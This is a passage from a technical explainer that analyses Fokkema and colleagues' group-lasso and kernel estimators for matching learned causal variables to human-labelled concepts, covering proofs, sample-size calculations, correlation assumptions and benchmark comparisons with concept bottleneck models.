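$$\|\hat\beta_i^j - \beta_i^j\| \le c\lambda\sqrt{p}, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{24}{7(a-1)}$$

The pairing follows from this bound if the true coefficients of the matching variable have a length of more than 2cλ√p. The length of their estimates can be smaller by at most cλ√p, so it is still more than cλ√p. The true coefficients of every other variable are zero, so their estimates have a length of at most cλ√p. The matching variable therefore has the highest score.

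The theorem applies to one concept at a time, so a person who only wants to find colour can run a single regression. A corollary covers the whole pairing. The match for each of the d concepts is wrong with probability at most δ/d, so the probability that any match is wrong is at most δ. If every match is correct, the highest scores in the rows form a one-to-one pairing, which must also have the highest total. The assignment step therefore finds the correct pairing with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof does not count cases where this step corrects mistakes like the one in the table.

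Lounici and colleagues select every group whose estimated length exceeds a threshold. Fokkema and colleagues can select the group with the greatest estimated length, since they know that only one group is relevant. Both methods require the true coefficients to have some minimum length. Lounici and colleagues call such a requirement inevitable because nobody can detect a relation that is much weaker than the noise. If λ = 4λ₀ and δ = 1/n, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the number of labels n grows, so the required length falls and the method eventually finds any relation, however weak.

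### Why the theorem holds

The first of the proof's three steps shows that the noise is small compared with the penalty. Since the noise is normally distributed and the features have variance one, the average product of the noise and a feature is also normal, with standard deviation s/√n. For a group of p features, the squared length of the vector of these averages follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal variables. Known bounds on this distribution imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ/d, the length is at most λ√p/2 for all d groups at once.

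The second step uses the fact that the group lasso's solution minimises its objective. At the minimum, whatever the regression leaves unexplained can have an average product with any group of features of at most λ√p/2. Otherwise, changing that group's coefficients would reduce the squared error by more than it added to the penalty. Write Δ for the difference between the estimated and the true coefficients, and Σ for the matrix of correlations between all the features. Adding the two limits gives

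$$\|(\Sigma\Delta)^j\| \le \lambda\sqrt{p}$$

for every group j.

This bounds ΣΔ, whereas the theorem is about Δ. The third step closes the gap. If the learned variables were completely uncorrelated, Σ would be the identity matrix, ΣΔ would equal Δ, and c would be 1. With correlations, an error in one variable's coefficients can compensate for an error in another's. A separate bound limits the lengths of all the errors added together to

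$$\frac{24\lambda\sqrt{p}}{1-1/a}$$

The correlations multiply these errors by small numbers. Correlations between counterpart features contribute at most 1/(14a) times the sum, and the remaining correlations contribute at most the same again. Together they add

$$\frac{2}{14a}\cdot\frac{24\lambda\sqrt p}{1-1/a} = \frac{24}{7(a-1)}\,\lambda\sqrt p$$

which is the second part of c.

### How many labels the guarantee needs

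To turn the theorem into a number of labels, we can choose the largest acceptable error E and require cλ√p ≤ E. With the penalty at its lowest permitted value, 4λ₀, this becomes

$$\frac{8cs}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)} \le E$$

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2 s^2\big(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\big)}{E^2}$$

For example, take one feature per variable (p = 1), a noise level of s = 0.1, a = 2, a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05) and an error of at most E = 0.5. Then c = 1 + 24/7 ≈ 4.43. For ten concepts, log(d/δ) = log 200 ≈ 5.3, so the bracket is 1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9. Multiplying by 64 × 4.43² × 0.1² and dividing by 0.5² gives about 2,500 pictures, each labelled with a value for every concept.

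| Concepts | Labelled pictures |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 |

The number of concepts has little effect on how many pictures are needed, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Multiplying it by ten adds about 1,000 pictures. Using more features per variable also requires fairly few extra pictures. With ten features per variable instead of one, ten concepts need about 3,700 pictures, although the limit on some of the correlations becomes ten times stricter.

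The noise and the permitted error matter much more. An error of at most 0.5 guarantees the correct pairing only if the true coefficient is above 1. With one feature, the concept's values then have to vary at least ten times as much as the noise in the labels. People's ratings may be much less consistent than that. If the noise level is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the number of pictures needed for ten concepts rises to about 63,000.

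These numbers are much larger than the twenty or so labels that seemed enough for the block photographs. With three concepts and 20 labels, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 5, which is too loose to be useful for a coefficient near 1. Twenty labels may still be enough, because at a noise level of 0.1, an ordinary regression coefficient would typically be off by around 0.02, as long as the three learned variables were not strongly correlated.

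Much of the difference comes from the constants. With 2,500 labels and ten concepts, the formula gives a λ of about 0.11. If the learned variables are uncorrelated, a penalty of this strength lowers the correct coefficient by about 0.06, and noise typically changes it by only 0.002. The theorem allows for an error of 0.5 because it has to cover the worst case its assumptions permit. It is therefore a better guide to how the number of labels grows with the number of concepts and the noise than to how many labels a particular project needs. Fokkema and colleagues found that the method worked with far fewer labels on their benchmarks.

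### Correlated variables

Fokkema and colleagues are motivated partly by correlated concepts, such as the cow and the mountain, but their theorem requires the learned variables to be close to independent. The correlation between any two must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. At that level, one variable explains about 0.5% of the other's variance. With a = 2, as in the calculation above, the limit is 1/28, and the explained variance falls to about 0.13%.

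A smaller value of a permits slightly more correlation but requires many more labels. The next table shows this trade-off for ten concepts, with the other values unchanged.

| a | Highest permitted correlation | c | Labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 35.3 | 159,000 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 4.4 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 1.9 | 440 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 240 |

The condition applies to correlations in the labelled sample, so it can fail by chance even when the learned variables are completely independent. In a random sample of n pictures, chance produces correlations of around 1/√n between independent variables, or 0.02 for 2,500 pictures. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair has a correlation above 1/28 in a sample of that size is about 97%. Reducing this probability to 5% would require more than 8,000 pictures. The last two rows of the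 table are even less realistic for a random sample, since they combine a stricter limit with fewer pictures.

The encoder computes the learned variables before anyone labels a picture, so a person can first check the correlations between these variables and then choose pictures to label that reduce them. If most red blocks are on the left, for example, they can include more pictures of red blocks on the right. The theorem still holds for pictures chosen this way because it treats the learned variables as fixed and only the label noise as random. However, the collection must contain enough of the unusual pictures, such as cows without mountains.

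Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of low correlation is a limitation, but they report that the method still worked in experiments with much stronger correlations. They think this suggests that the theory could be improved. In the abstract of their paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they similarly claim that the whole pipeline's concepts are often more accurate than those of other concept bottleneck models "even in settings with strong correlations between concepts".

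Research on the lasso supports their view that the limit is stricter than necessary. The number 14 is partly a result of allowing several features per variable. Lounici and colleagues explain that an earlier version of their condition used 7, and that they raised it to 14 because features may correlate with features other than their counterparts. With one feature per variable there are no such correlations, so a limit of 1/7 would be enough.

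*Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) notes that limits on the highest correlation between any two inputs are also known to be generally pessimistic. *Near-ideal model selection by $\ell_1$ minimization* (2008) observes that the lasso works very well in practice with many more relevant variables than proofs based on these limits allow. The same paper shows that some limit is still necessary, because the lasso fails on typical problems with several relevant variables when the inputs are strongly correlated.

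Matching is easier than those problems because each concept has only one relevant variable. With unlimited data, the lasso's success depends on the irrepresentable condition, which *A Component Lasso* (2013) explains as a limit on how well the relevant variables can predict the irrelevant ones. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), a weak form of the condition is necessary for the lasso to give every coefficient the right sign, and a slightly stronger form is sufficient. If only one variable is relevant and each variable has one feature, the stronger form requires only that the relevant variable's correlations with the others stay below some fixed number less than 1.

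Without noise, the penalty lowers the coefficient of the right variable by λ/2, so a small part of the concept remains unexplained. A second variable whose correlation with the first is 0.8 can explain only 0.8 × λ/2 of this remainder. It would need more than λ/2 to get a nonzero coefficient, so its coefficient stays at zero. A high correlation leaves less room for noise, so the method needs more labels, but a match is still possible.

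Picking the highest score requires even less than this, since the wrong scores don't have to be exactly zero. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the lasso's coefficients can approach the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails and the method keeps some irrelevant variables. So we have good reasons to expect correct matches at correlations well above 1/14. These reasons don't replace the theorem, though, because they don't give the number of labels needed at a correlation of, say, 0.5.

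### Errors from the first step

The theorem assumes that the encoder has separated the causal variables perfectly. It also assumes that each concept matches one of those variables up to a conversion, which is doubtful for many concepts. The 5% chance of failure in the calculation covers only noise in the labels, and the bound does not apply if the encoder has mixed two variables.

A small amount of mixing may leave the pairing intact. Suppose that position and light vary independently, each with a variance of one. The first learned variable is the position, but the second is the light plus 0.2 times the position, rescaled to a variance of one. Recovering the light then takes both variables:

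$$\text{light} = 1.02\,M_2 - 0.20\,M_1$$

The score for M₂ is still much higher, so the method pairs it with light. But if a conversion uses only M₂, its estimate of the light will change whenever the block moves. More labels do not correct this, since they only make the estimates of the two coefficients more precise. The mixing also gives M₁ and M₂ a correlation of about 0.2, which exceeds the theorem's limit even though position and light are independent.

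With stronger mixing, the pairing fails too. If the network stores the scaled sum and difference of position and colour, each concept depends equally on both learned variables, and all four true coefficients have an absolute value of 0.71. The two possible pairings have the same total, so the choice between them depends on noise in the labels. The problem is at least visible in the table of scores, because no variable stands out in either row.

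Part of the theory could be extended to cover slight mixing, because Lounici and colleagues prove a bound for coefficients that are only approximately limited to a few groups. Applied to matching, the error in predicting the concept would be at most twice that of the best prediction from a single learned variable, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. In the example with light, M₂ alone leaves about 4% of the variance unexplained, so the bound would approach 8%. The bound limits prediction error but does not guarantee the right pairing.

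Fokkema and colleagues concede that perfect separation is "not realistic in many domains". They report that their estimators worked on learned variables that were not fully separated, and they hope that a theory with a weaker condition on correlations would also allow for imperfect encoders. For now, the guarantee covers only the step from M to C. It does not give a user who trains an encoder on a finite set of photographs an overall probability that the final concepts are correct.

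### Noise and the type of concept

The theorem also assumes that the label noise follows a bell curve, has the same spread for every picture and is independent from one picture to the next. The bell curve is probably the least important of these assumptions. Lounici and colleagues extend their results to any noise whose fourth power has a finite average, which allows large errors to be more frequent than under a bell curve. They prove this for several regressions that share the same relevant variables, so the argument would need adapting to concepts that each depend on a different variable.

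Systematic errors are more harmful. If a person tends to rate dark blocks as less brightly lit than they are, the errors in the labels for light depend on colour. These labels then depend on two learned variables, so the regression correctly uses both, and collecting more labels from the same person does not change that. Arguably, this person's concept of light includes some colour, in which case the assumption of one variable per concept has failed.

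The user also needs the noise level s to set the penalty, and the theorem doesn't provide an estimate of it. Asking a person to rate the same pictures twice would give a rough figure, but it would miss errors the person makes both times.

The features must also be able to express the true conversion. If the concept is a nonlinear function of m and the only feature is m itself, the linear model is wrong no matter how many labels there are. Fokkema and colleagues also propose a kernel-based estimator without this requirement, but it guarantees a correct pairing only in the limit of unlimited data.

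A model with bell-curve noise does not fit concepts such as "has a tail", whose labels are only yes or no. For these, Fokkema and colleagues use a logistic version of the group lasso, which predicts the probability of a yes. They tested it in experiments but have no theoretical analysis of it. They add that most current methods for the first step cannot identify discrete variables that depend on one another, so the encoder would not be guaranteed to identify many yes-or-no concepts either.

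## Matching curved relations, groups of variables and yes-or-no concepts

The linear estimator can fit only conversions that its features can express. Fokkema and colleagues' second estimator does not fix the shape of the conversion in advance.

### A curve for each learned variable

This estimator uses kernels. A kernel κ(m, m′) measures how similar two values of a learned variable are. The Laplacian kernel, for example, is

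$$\kappa(m, m') = e^{-|m-m'|}$$

It equals 1 for identical values and about 0.37 for values one unit apart. With m′ fixed, its graph over m is a peak centred at m′. Adding up many peaks with different positive and negative heights produces curves of almost any shape. These curves and their limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, written ℋ.

Each curve in the space has a norm, which is larger for steeper curves. With the Laplacian kernel, a curve that rises from −1 to 1 over one unit has a norm of at least 1.8, and one that makes the same rise within a tenth of a unit has a norm of at least 4.6.

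The estimator fits one curve β^j for each learned variable and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big(C_i^{(\ell)} - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta^j(M_j^{(\ell)})\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\beta^j\|_{\mathcal{H}_j}$$

This is the group lasso with curves in place of lists of coefficients. The penalty can remove a variable by setting its whole curve to zero. The norm of each curve is the match score, and the assignment step works as before.

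### Making the problem finite

A computer cannot search through all possible curves, but it doesn't have to. We can split any curve into a sum of peaks centred at the labelled values and a remainder that is orthogonal to all those peaks. In this kind of space, the value of a curve at a point equals its inner product with the peak centred there. The remainder is therefore zero at every labelled value. It does not improve the fit, but it adds to the norm, so the best curve has no remainder:

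$$\hat\beta^j(m) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} c^j_\ell\, \kappa_j(m, M_j^{(\ell)})$$

This result is the representer theorem. With 50 labelled pictures and ten learned variables, the computer has to find 500 heights for each concept.

Standard group lasso software penalises the ordinary length of each list of numbers. The norm of a curve is different, because neighbouring peaks overlap. If K_j is the table of similarities between all pairs of labelled values, the squared norm is (c^j)ᵀK_j c^j. Fokkema and colleagues solve this with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes K_j as L_jL_jᵀ, where L_j has only zeros above its diagonal. Setting γ^j = L_jᵀc^j turns the problem into

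$$\min_{\gamma}\; \frac{1}{n}\Big\|C_i - \sum_{j=1}^{d} L_j\gamma^j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\gamma^j\|$$

Here C_i is the list of all n labels for the concept. This is an ordinary group lasso with the columns of L_j as features, so existing software can solve it.

Each learned variable has a table of similarities that grows with the square of the number of labels, so 10,000 labels produce a table of 100 million entries. To avoid computing the full tables, the researchers use a Nyström approximation, which estimates each one from a small sample of its columns. In their benchmark experiments, they used at most 20 components per variable.

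### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the kernel estimator is consistent, meaning that the probability of finding the correct pairing approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. The penalty λₙ has to satisfy

$$\lambda_n \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{n}\,\lambda_n \to \infty$$

The penalty λₙ must vanish as the number of labels n grows, because it shrinks every curve, including the right one. But noise makes irrelevant variables look useful by an amount of order 1/√n, and the penalty has to stay well above that level to remove them. For example, λₙ = n^(−1/4) meets both requirements. It falls from 0.1 for 10,000 labels to 0.01 for 100 million, while its ratio to 1/√n rises from 10 to 100.

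The theorem has four assumptions, which the paper labels A to D:

- **A.** The kernels are well behaved. No learned variable is constant, and the similarities do not take extreme values too often. Bounded kernels such as the Laplacian always meet the requirement on extreme values.
- **B.** The learned variables are not too dependent on one another. A network that stored a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit would violate this, because a curve for one could replace a curve for the other.
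- **C.** The concept is a curve of one learned variable plus a constant and noise. The noise averages zero for every picture, and its variance stays between two positive limits. The concept may also contain a part that the model cannot express, as long as that part is uncorrelated with every curve in the spaces.
- **D.** The true curve is somewhat smoother than the function space requires, and it does not depend on values that hardly ever occur in the data.

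Some of these assumptions are weaker than those of the linear theorem. The noise does not have to follow a bell curve or have the same spread for every picture. Assumption B also has no numerical limit like 1/14, and two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9 can satisfy it.

However, the appendix adds a condition that the theorem's statement omits. The proof uses a result from *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2007), which requires a limit on how well the irrelevant variables can substitute for the relevant one. This condition can fail if a concept is a wiggly function of M₁ that resembles a smooth function of M₂. The smooth function has a smaller norm, so the estimator may keep a function of M₂ even with unlimited labels.

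As with the linear estimator, this is probably less of a problem for matching, which only needs the right variable to have the highest score. Bach also proves that if the penalty uses squared norms, the estimated curves approach the true ones without the extra condition. The true curves of the wrong variables are all zero, so the largest estimated curve would eventually belong to the right variable.

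None of this gives a user with 50 labels the probability that the pairing is correct. The theorem doesn't determine the penalty either. Both 0.1 × n^(−1/4) and 10 × n^(−1/4) meet its requirements, but with 50 labels the first is 0.04 and the second is 3.8. The smaller penalty might fit noise, and the larger one might set every curve to zero. Bach's bound for squared norms does include a rate, but with a penalty proportional to n^(−1/3), the bound on the error shrinks only like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many labels. The bound also contains unknown constants, and it assumes a fixed number of learned variables, so it does not show how many more labels a larger representation needs.

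### When rank correlation is enough

When each variable and concept is a single number, Spearman correlation is a much simpler method that can often find the pairing. It replaces each value with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation, so it uses only the order of the values. A continuous, invertible conversion between single numbers is monotone, meaning it either preserves this order or reverses it.

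Suppose a learned variable takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the concept is 10 to the power of the variable. Their ordinary correlation is only 0.76 because the relation is so curved, but their Spearman correlation is exactly 1. If the concept fell as the variable rose, the Spearman correlation would be −1, so a user would compare absolute values and then run the assignment step, without needing a kernel or a penalty.

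Spearman correlation finds only the pairing, so the conversion takes a separate regression, whereas the estimators of Fokkema and colleagues find both at once. Spearman correlation can also miss a concept that rises and then falls, such as how close the block is to the middle of the table. If the block is equally likely to be on either side, the correlation between this concept and position is about zero, even though position determines the concept. In simulations where the conversions were not invertible, Fokkema and colleagues found that correlations failed to recover the pairing, while their estimator succeeded if they tuned the penalty well. However, a concept like closeness to the middle does not meet the strict definition of a match, because two positions can give the same value.

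### An angle stored as two numbers

Regression has a clearer advantage when a concept depends on a group of learned variables. Angles are a common example. A block turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, so a single number for the angle would have to jump somewhere. A network can avoid the jump by storing the angle θ as two variables, M₁ = cos θ and M₂ = sin θ.

Suppose that all angles are equally likely and that the concept is how directly the block's painted side faces a window:

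$$C = \cos(\theta + 45^\circ) = 0.71\,M_1 - 0.71\,M_2$$

The concept's correlation is 0.71 with M₁ and −0.71 with M₂, so an unrelated variable that happened to have a correlation of 0.8 would rank above both. Adding M₁ and M₂ first, as Fokkema and colleagues did for groups in their correlation baselines, makes things worse here, because the sum has zero correlation with the concept.

The group lasso keeps or removes M₁ and M₂ together. After each is rescaled to a variance of one, their coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5. The Euclidean norm of these coefficients is 0.71, which equals the concept's standard deviation, so the group accounts for all of the concept's variation.

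Fokkema and colleagues extend the linear theorem to groups of different sizes. The penalty on each group is proportional to the square root of its number of features, so that large groups do not gain an advantage from having more coefficients. If the smallest group has p_min features and the largest has p_max, the error bound becomes

$$\|\hat\beta_i^j - \beta_i^j\| \le c\lambda\sqrt{p_{\max}}$$

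The limits on correlations are also multiplied by √(p_min/p_max). If the smallest group has one feature and the largest has four, the highest permitted correlation between counterpart features falls by half.

Uneven groups also require more labels. In the earlier calculation (ten concepts, a noise level of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.5), the guarantee requires about 3,000 labelled pictures if every group has four features, but about 10,000 if the groups range from one feature to four. This is because the smallest group determines the penalty and the largest determines the bound. A user can reduce the number of labels by giving single variables more features, for example with a spline, to make the groups closer in size.

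The theorem applies a separate set of features to each number in a group, so the concept has to be a function of M₁ plus a function of M₂. The angle in degrees does not have this form. At 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, the cosine and sine take all four combinations of 0.71 and −0.71. If the angle were a sum of two such functions, its values at 45 and 225 degrees would have the same total as its values at 135 and 315 degrees, but the totals are 270 and 450.

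The kernel estimator can handle this because a kernel can compare whole groups, for instance by the distance between two points (M₁, M₂). The curves it fits then become surfaces over M₁ and M₂. But a surface still cannot fit the jump from 359 degrees to 0, so it is better to collect labels without a jump, such as how directly the block faces the window.

Both estimators also require information about which learned variables belong together. CITRIS provides a grouping. Fokkema and colleagues instead trained a small network on each of the 32 learned numbers in their image experiments to predict the true causal variables, and formed the groups from the results. Someone without access to the true variables would need extra labels for this step.

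### Yes-or-no concepts

For yes-or-no labels, the logistic version of the group lasso uses the formula

$$P(C_i = 1 \mid M) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b_i - \sum_{j}\varphi(M_j)^\top\beta_i^j\big)}$$

Here b_i is a constant. The method replaces the squared error with the average negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The penalty, the scores and the assignment step stay the same.

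The linear theorem does not cover this version, because the variance of a yes-or-no label depends on the probability of a yes. Very consistent labels cause another problem. If a person calls a block "large" exactly when its size is above 5, a steeper logistic curve always fits better. Without a penalty, the coefficient would grow forever, and there is no finite true coefficient for the estimate to approach. The right variable may still get the highest score, but proving this would take a different argument.

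Yes-or-no labels also contain less information about the conversion. Labels of "bright" and "dim" show where the boundary lies on the learned variable, but not how a rating from one to five would change on either side of it.

If the causal variable itself has only two values, the encoder needs an identifiability guarantee for discrete variables, which most current methods lack. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves identifiability for such variables. One step of the proof rules out relabelling a variable's values, such as swapping yes and no. With an encoder that has this guarantee, one could match a variable to a concept by counting how often its values agree with the concept's labels. An unrelated variable that is yes half of the time would have only about a 0.1% chance of agreeing with ten labels in a row.

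### Choosing the features

The choice depends mainly on the shape of the conversion and the number of labels. The table shows how many coefficients each option requires per concept with ten single learned variables and 50 labels.

| Option | Coefficients | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The variable itself | 10 | Straight-line conversions, or very few labels |
| Cubic splines with four knots | 60 | Smooth curves that a person wants to inspect |
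| Eight random Fourier features | 80 | Curves of unknown shape |
| Full kernel | 500 | Groups whose numbers act together, with more labels |

Using the variable itself is the natural choice if the encoder recovers variables up to permutation and scaling and the concept uses a similar scale. It can often find the right pairing for a curved relation too, since a rising curve usually correlates with a straight line, but some of the converted values will be wrong.

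Splines are a sensible default for encoders that recover each variable only up to a smooth transformation. Their pieces join at points called knots, and more knots allow more complicated curves. The group lasso does not force the fitted curve to always rise or always fall, but a person can plot the curve to check whether it does.

Random Fourier features approximate a kernel with a fixed number of randomly drawn waves. This keeps the problem small, but the individual waves have no meaning, and a different draw can give a different fit.

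A full kernel is worth the extra computation mostly for groups of variables, where it can capture relations that separate curves for each variable would miss. The learned variables first need a common scale, because a kernel depends on distances and the encoder's units are arbitrary. With the Laplacian kernel, a variable that ranges only from 0 to 0.01 would make all pictures look nearly identical. A Nyström approximation of fixed size reduces the computation, but the consistency theorem does not cover it.

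Fokkema and colleagues also tested combining two of these options. They used the variables themselves to find the pairing on 20% of the labelled data, then used the rest to fit a cubic spline for each matched pair. With 50 labels, that means ten for the pairing and 40 for the splines. If the pairing is harder to find than the curves are to fit, a user could give the pairing a larger share, or find it with rank correlation on all 50 labels before fitting the splines.

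## How the estimators perform on benchmarks

Fokkema and colleagues tested their estimators on four synthetic datasets. A program had generated each dataset from causal variables with known values, so they could check every match against the truth. They used two scores for this. The first, permutation error, is the share of concepts that the method pairs with the wrong learned variable:

$$\text{permutation error} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(i) \neq \pi(i)\}$$

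Swapping two of ten concepts gives an error of 0.2. Pairing all ten at random gets one right on average, so the average error is 0.9.

The second score, R², measures how well the converted variable predicts its concept:

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_\ell \big(C_i^{(\ell)} - \hat C_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2}{\sum_\ell \big(C_i^{(\ell)} - \bar C_i\big)^2}\right)$$

Here Ĉ_i is the prediction from the matched variable alone, and C̄_i is the concept's average. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

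### Toy data with controlled correlation

The toy dataset has no encoder. The researchers drew the learned variables directly from a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, then computed the concepts from them. In one version, the functions that convert variables to concepts were curves that the estimator's features can express exactly, and in the other they were invertible curves picked at random from a fixed list.

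Increasing the number of variables from 5 to 100 barely changed the permutation error, as the theorem predicts. The error also stayed low at correlations far above the theorem's limit of 1/14, although strong correlations required a well-chosen penalty. When the features could express the conversions, penalties around λ₀, a quarter of the theorem's minimum, worked well.

Most of the tests behind Fokkema and colleagues' claim that the estimator does "even better than theory predicts" fall outside the theory. The experiments on correlation used 60 variables and 1,000 training examples. Even if the variables are independent, chance alone pushes about 42 of the 1,770 pairs above a correlation of 1/14, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these tests, even at ρ = 0.

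### Pairing the variables of a trained encoder

The next two datasets, called action sparsity and temporal sparsity, each have ten causal variables. A neural network with random weights turns the ten values into an observation of 20 numbers rather than an image. In the first dataset, each variable depends on two of the actions that someone takes. In the second, each variable depends on its own previous value and on the previous values of the variables before it in a fixed order. Each dataset contains a million observations, and the encoders trained on 80% of them.

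On action sparsity, the linear estimator needed few labels to match the variables from DMS-VAE, the encoder designed to find sparse effects. Its permutation error was 0.25 with five labelled examples, 0.03 with ten and 0.00 with 20. By the earlier calculation, the theorem requires about 2,500 labels for ten concepts. Spearman correlation did almost as well as the linear estimator, with errors of 0.28, 0.04 and 0.00, so the group lasso added little to the pairing here. Splines needed more labels than straight lines because they have more coefficients to estimate, and their error was still 0.28 with ten labels.

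The choice of method mattered more for the variables from iVAE, the encoder that uses an auxiliary variable. The table shows the permutation error on the same dataset, averaged over 50 runs. The neural-network baseline trains a small network on each learned variable to predict all the causal variables, then picks the pairing with the best R² scores.

| Labels | Linear estimator | Spearman | Pearson | Neural network |
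|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The linear estimator outperforms the baselines once there are at least 100 labels, probably because it uses all the learned variables at once, whereas each baseline uses one variable at a time and can select a correlated variable instead of the right one. The neural networks also took 100 to 1,000 times as long to compute.

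For each number of labels, Fokkema and colleagues tried eight penalties and reported the best result. Someone with only 20 labels would have to choose a penalty without knowing which one works best, so the results for small samples are somewhat optimistic.

The other is the "true" pairing, which the researchers had to estimate because an encoder's variables come in an arbitrary order. They estimated it from the Pearson correlations between learned and causal variables in the test set. This works well if each learned variable clearly belongs to one causal variable, but if an encoder mixes causal variables, there may be no single correct pairing. It is also unclear why the Pearson baseline still disagreed with this reference pairing for 14% of the concepts at 10,000 labels, even though both use Pearson correlations.

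A variable can be paired with the right concept and still predict it poorly. With 10,000 labels, the neural networks reached an R² of 0.79 on the variables from DMS-VAE but only 0.31 on those from iVAE. With the same number of labels, the linear estimator paired all of iVAE's variables correctly, yet a typical variable explained less than a third of its concept's variance. Most of the remaining error comes from the encoder, so more labels cannot remove it.

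### Images of rotating objects

Temporal Causal3DIdent is a sequence of 250,000 computer-generated images, each showing one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a cow or a dragon. The causal variables are the object's position, rotation, hue and shape, the direction and hue of a spotlight, and the hue of the background. These variables influence one another over time. For example, the object's shape affects its hue in the next image.

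The researchers used two encoders, iVAE and CITRIS. CITRIS already assigns its learned variables to causal variables, so they shuffled its groups of learned variables to make the estimators recover the matching. In this experiment, both encoders relied on interventions, because iVAE's auxiliary variable included the log of interventions that CITRIS learns from.

With iVAE and 100 labels, the linear estimator and the neural networks made no pairing errors, while Spearman correlation had an error of 0.11 and Pearson correlation 0.24. With only 20 labels, the linear estimator's error was 0.24. These label counts leave out the extra labels a user would need to group the 32 learned numbers.

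The R² scores on the variables from CITRIS show when a curve is worth fitting:

| Labels | Straight line | Spline | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The R² of straight-line fits stops improving at about 0.5 because many of the true conversions are curved. The two-stage version, which finds the pairing before it fits splines, did badly with few labels. With 100 labels, it had a permutation error of 0.25 and an R² of −0.60, which is worse than always predicting the mean. It had only 20 labels for finding the pairs, and a spline fitted to the wrong variable can be far off. With 10,000 labels, it performed as well as the single-stage splines.

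### Two scores for impurity

Fokkema and colleagues also compared the whole pipeline with concept bottleneck models. They turned every concept into a yes-or-no variable by splitting it at the middle of its range, then created a random classification task from a few of the concepts. Label accuracy is the share of correct answers on that task.

They measured leakage with two scores from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). Both use the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The oracle impurity score starts with a table A, in which the entry A_ij is the AUC for predicting the true concept j from the learned concept i. A second table, A*, contains the same numbers for the true concepts. For k concepts, the score is

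$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\|A - A^*\|_F$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that size and colour are independent, and that the learned variable for size also predicts colour with an AUC of 0.9. The true size would give 0.5, so the tables differ by 0.4 in one place and the score is 0.4. If the method swaps the two concepts completely, all four entries are off by 0.5 and the score is 1. Using the true concepts as a reference means that a variable for "cow" does not lose points merely because cows and mountains are correlated.

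The niche impurity score is a test for information spread over several learned concepts, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains. For each true concept, it excludes the most closely related learned concepts, called the niche, and measures how well the others together predict the true concept, using AUC. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and niche sizes. A value of 0.5 means that the learned concepts outside the niche contain no information about the true concept.

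### Comparison with concept bottleneck models

The comparison included the ordinary bottleneck model, a hard version that passes on only a yes or no for each concept, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers. The table gives averages over ten random tasks. The pipeline combines DMS-VAE with the linear estimator for action sparsity, and CITRIS with splines for the images. The last two columns show the oracle impurity score, where lower is better.

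| Model | Label accuracy, 20 labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Impurity, 1,000 labels | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action sparsity** | | | | | | |
| Pipeline | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Hard bottleneck | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| **Images** | | | | | | |
| Pipeline | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
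| Bottleneck | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hard bottleneck | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CEM | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

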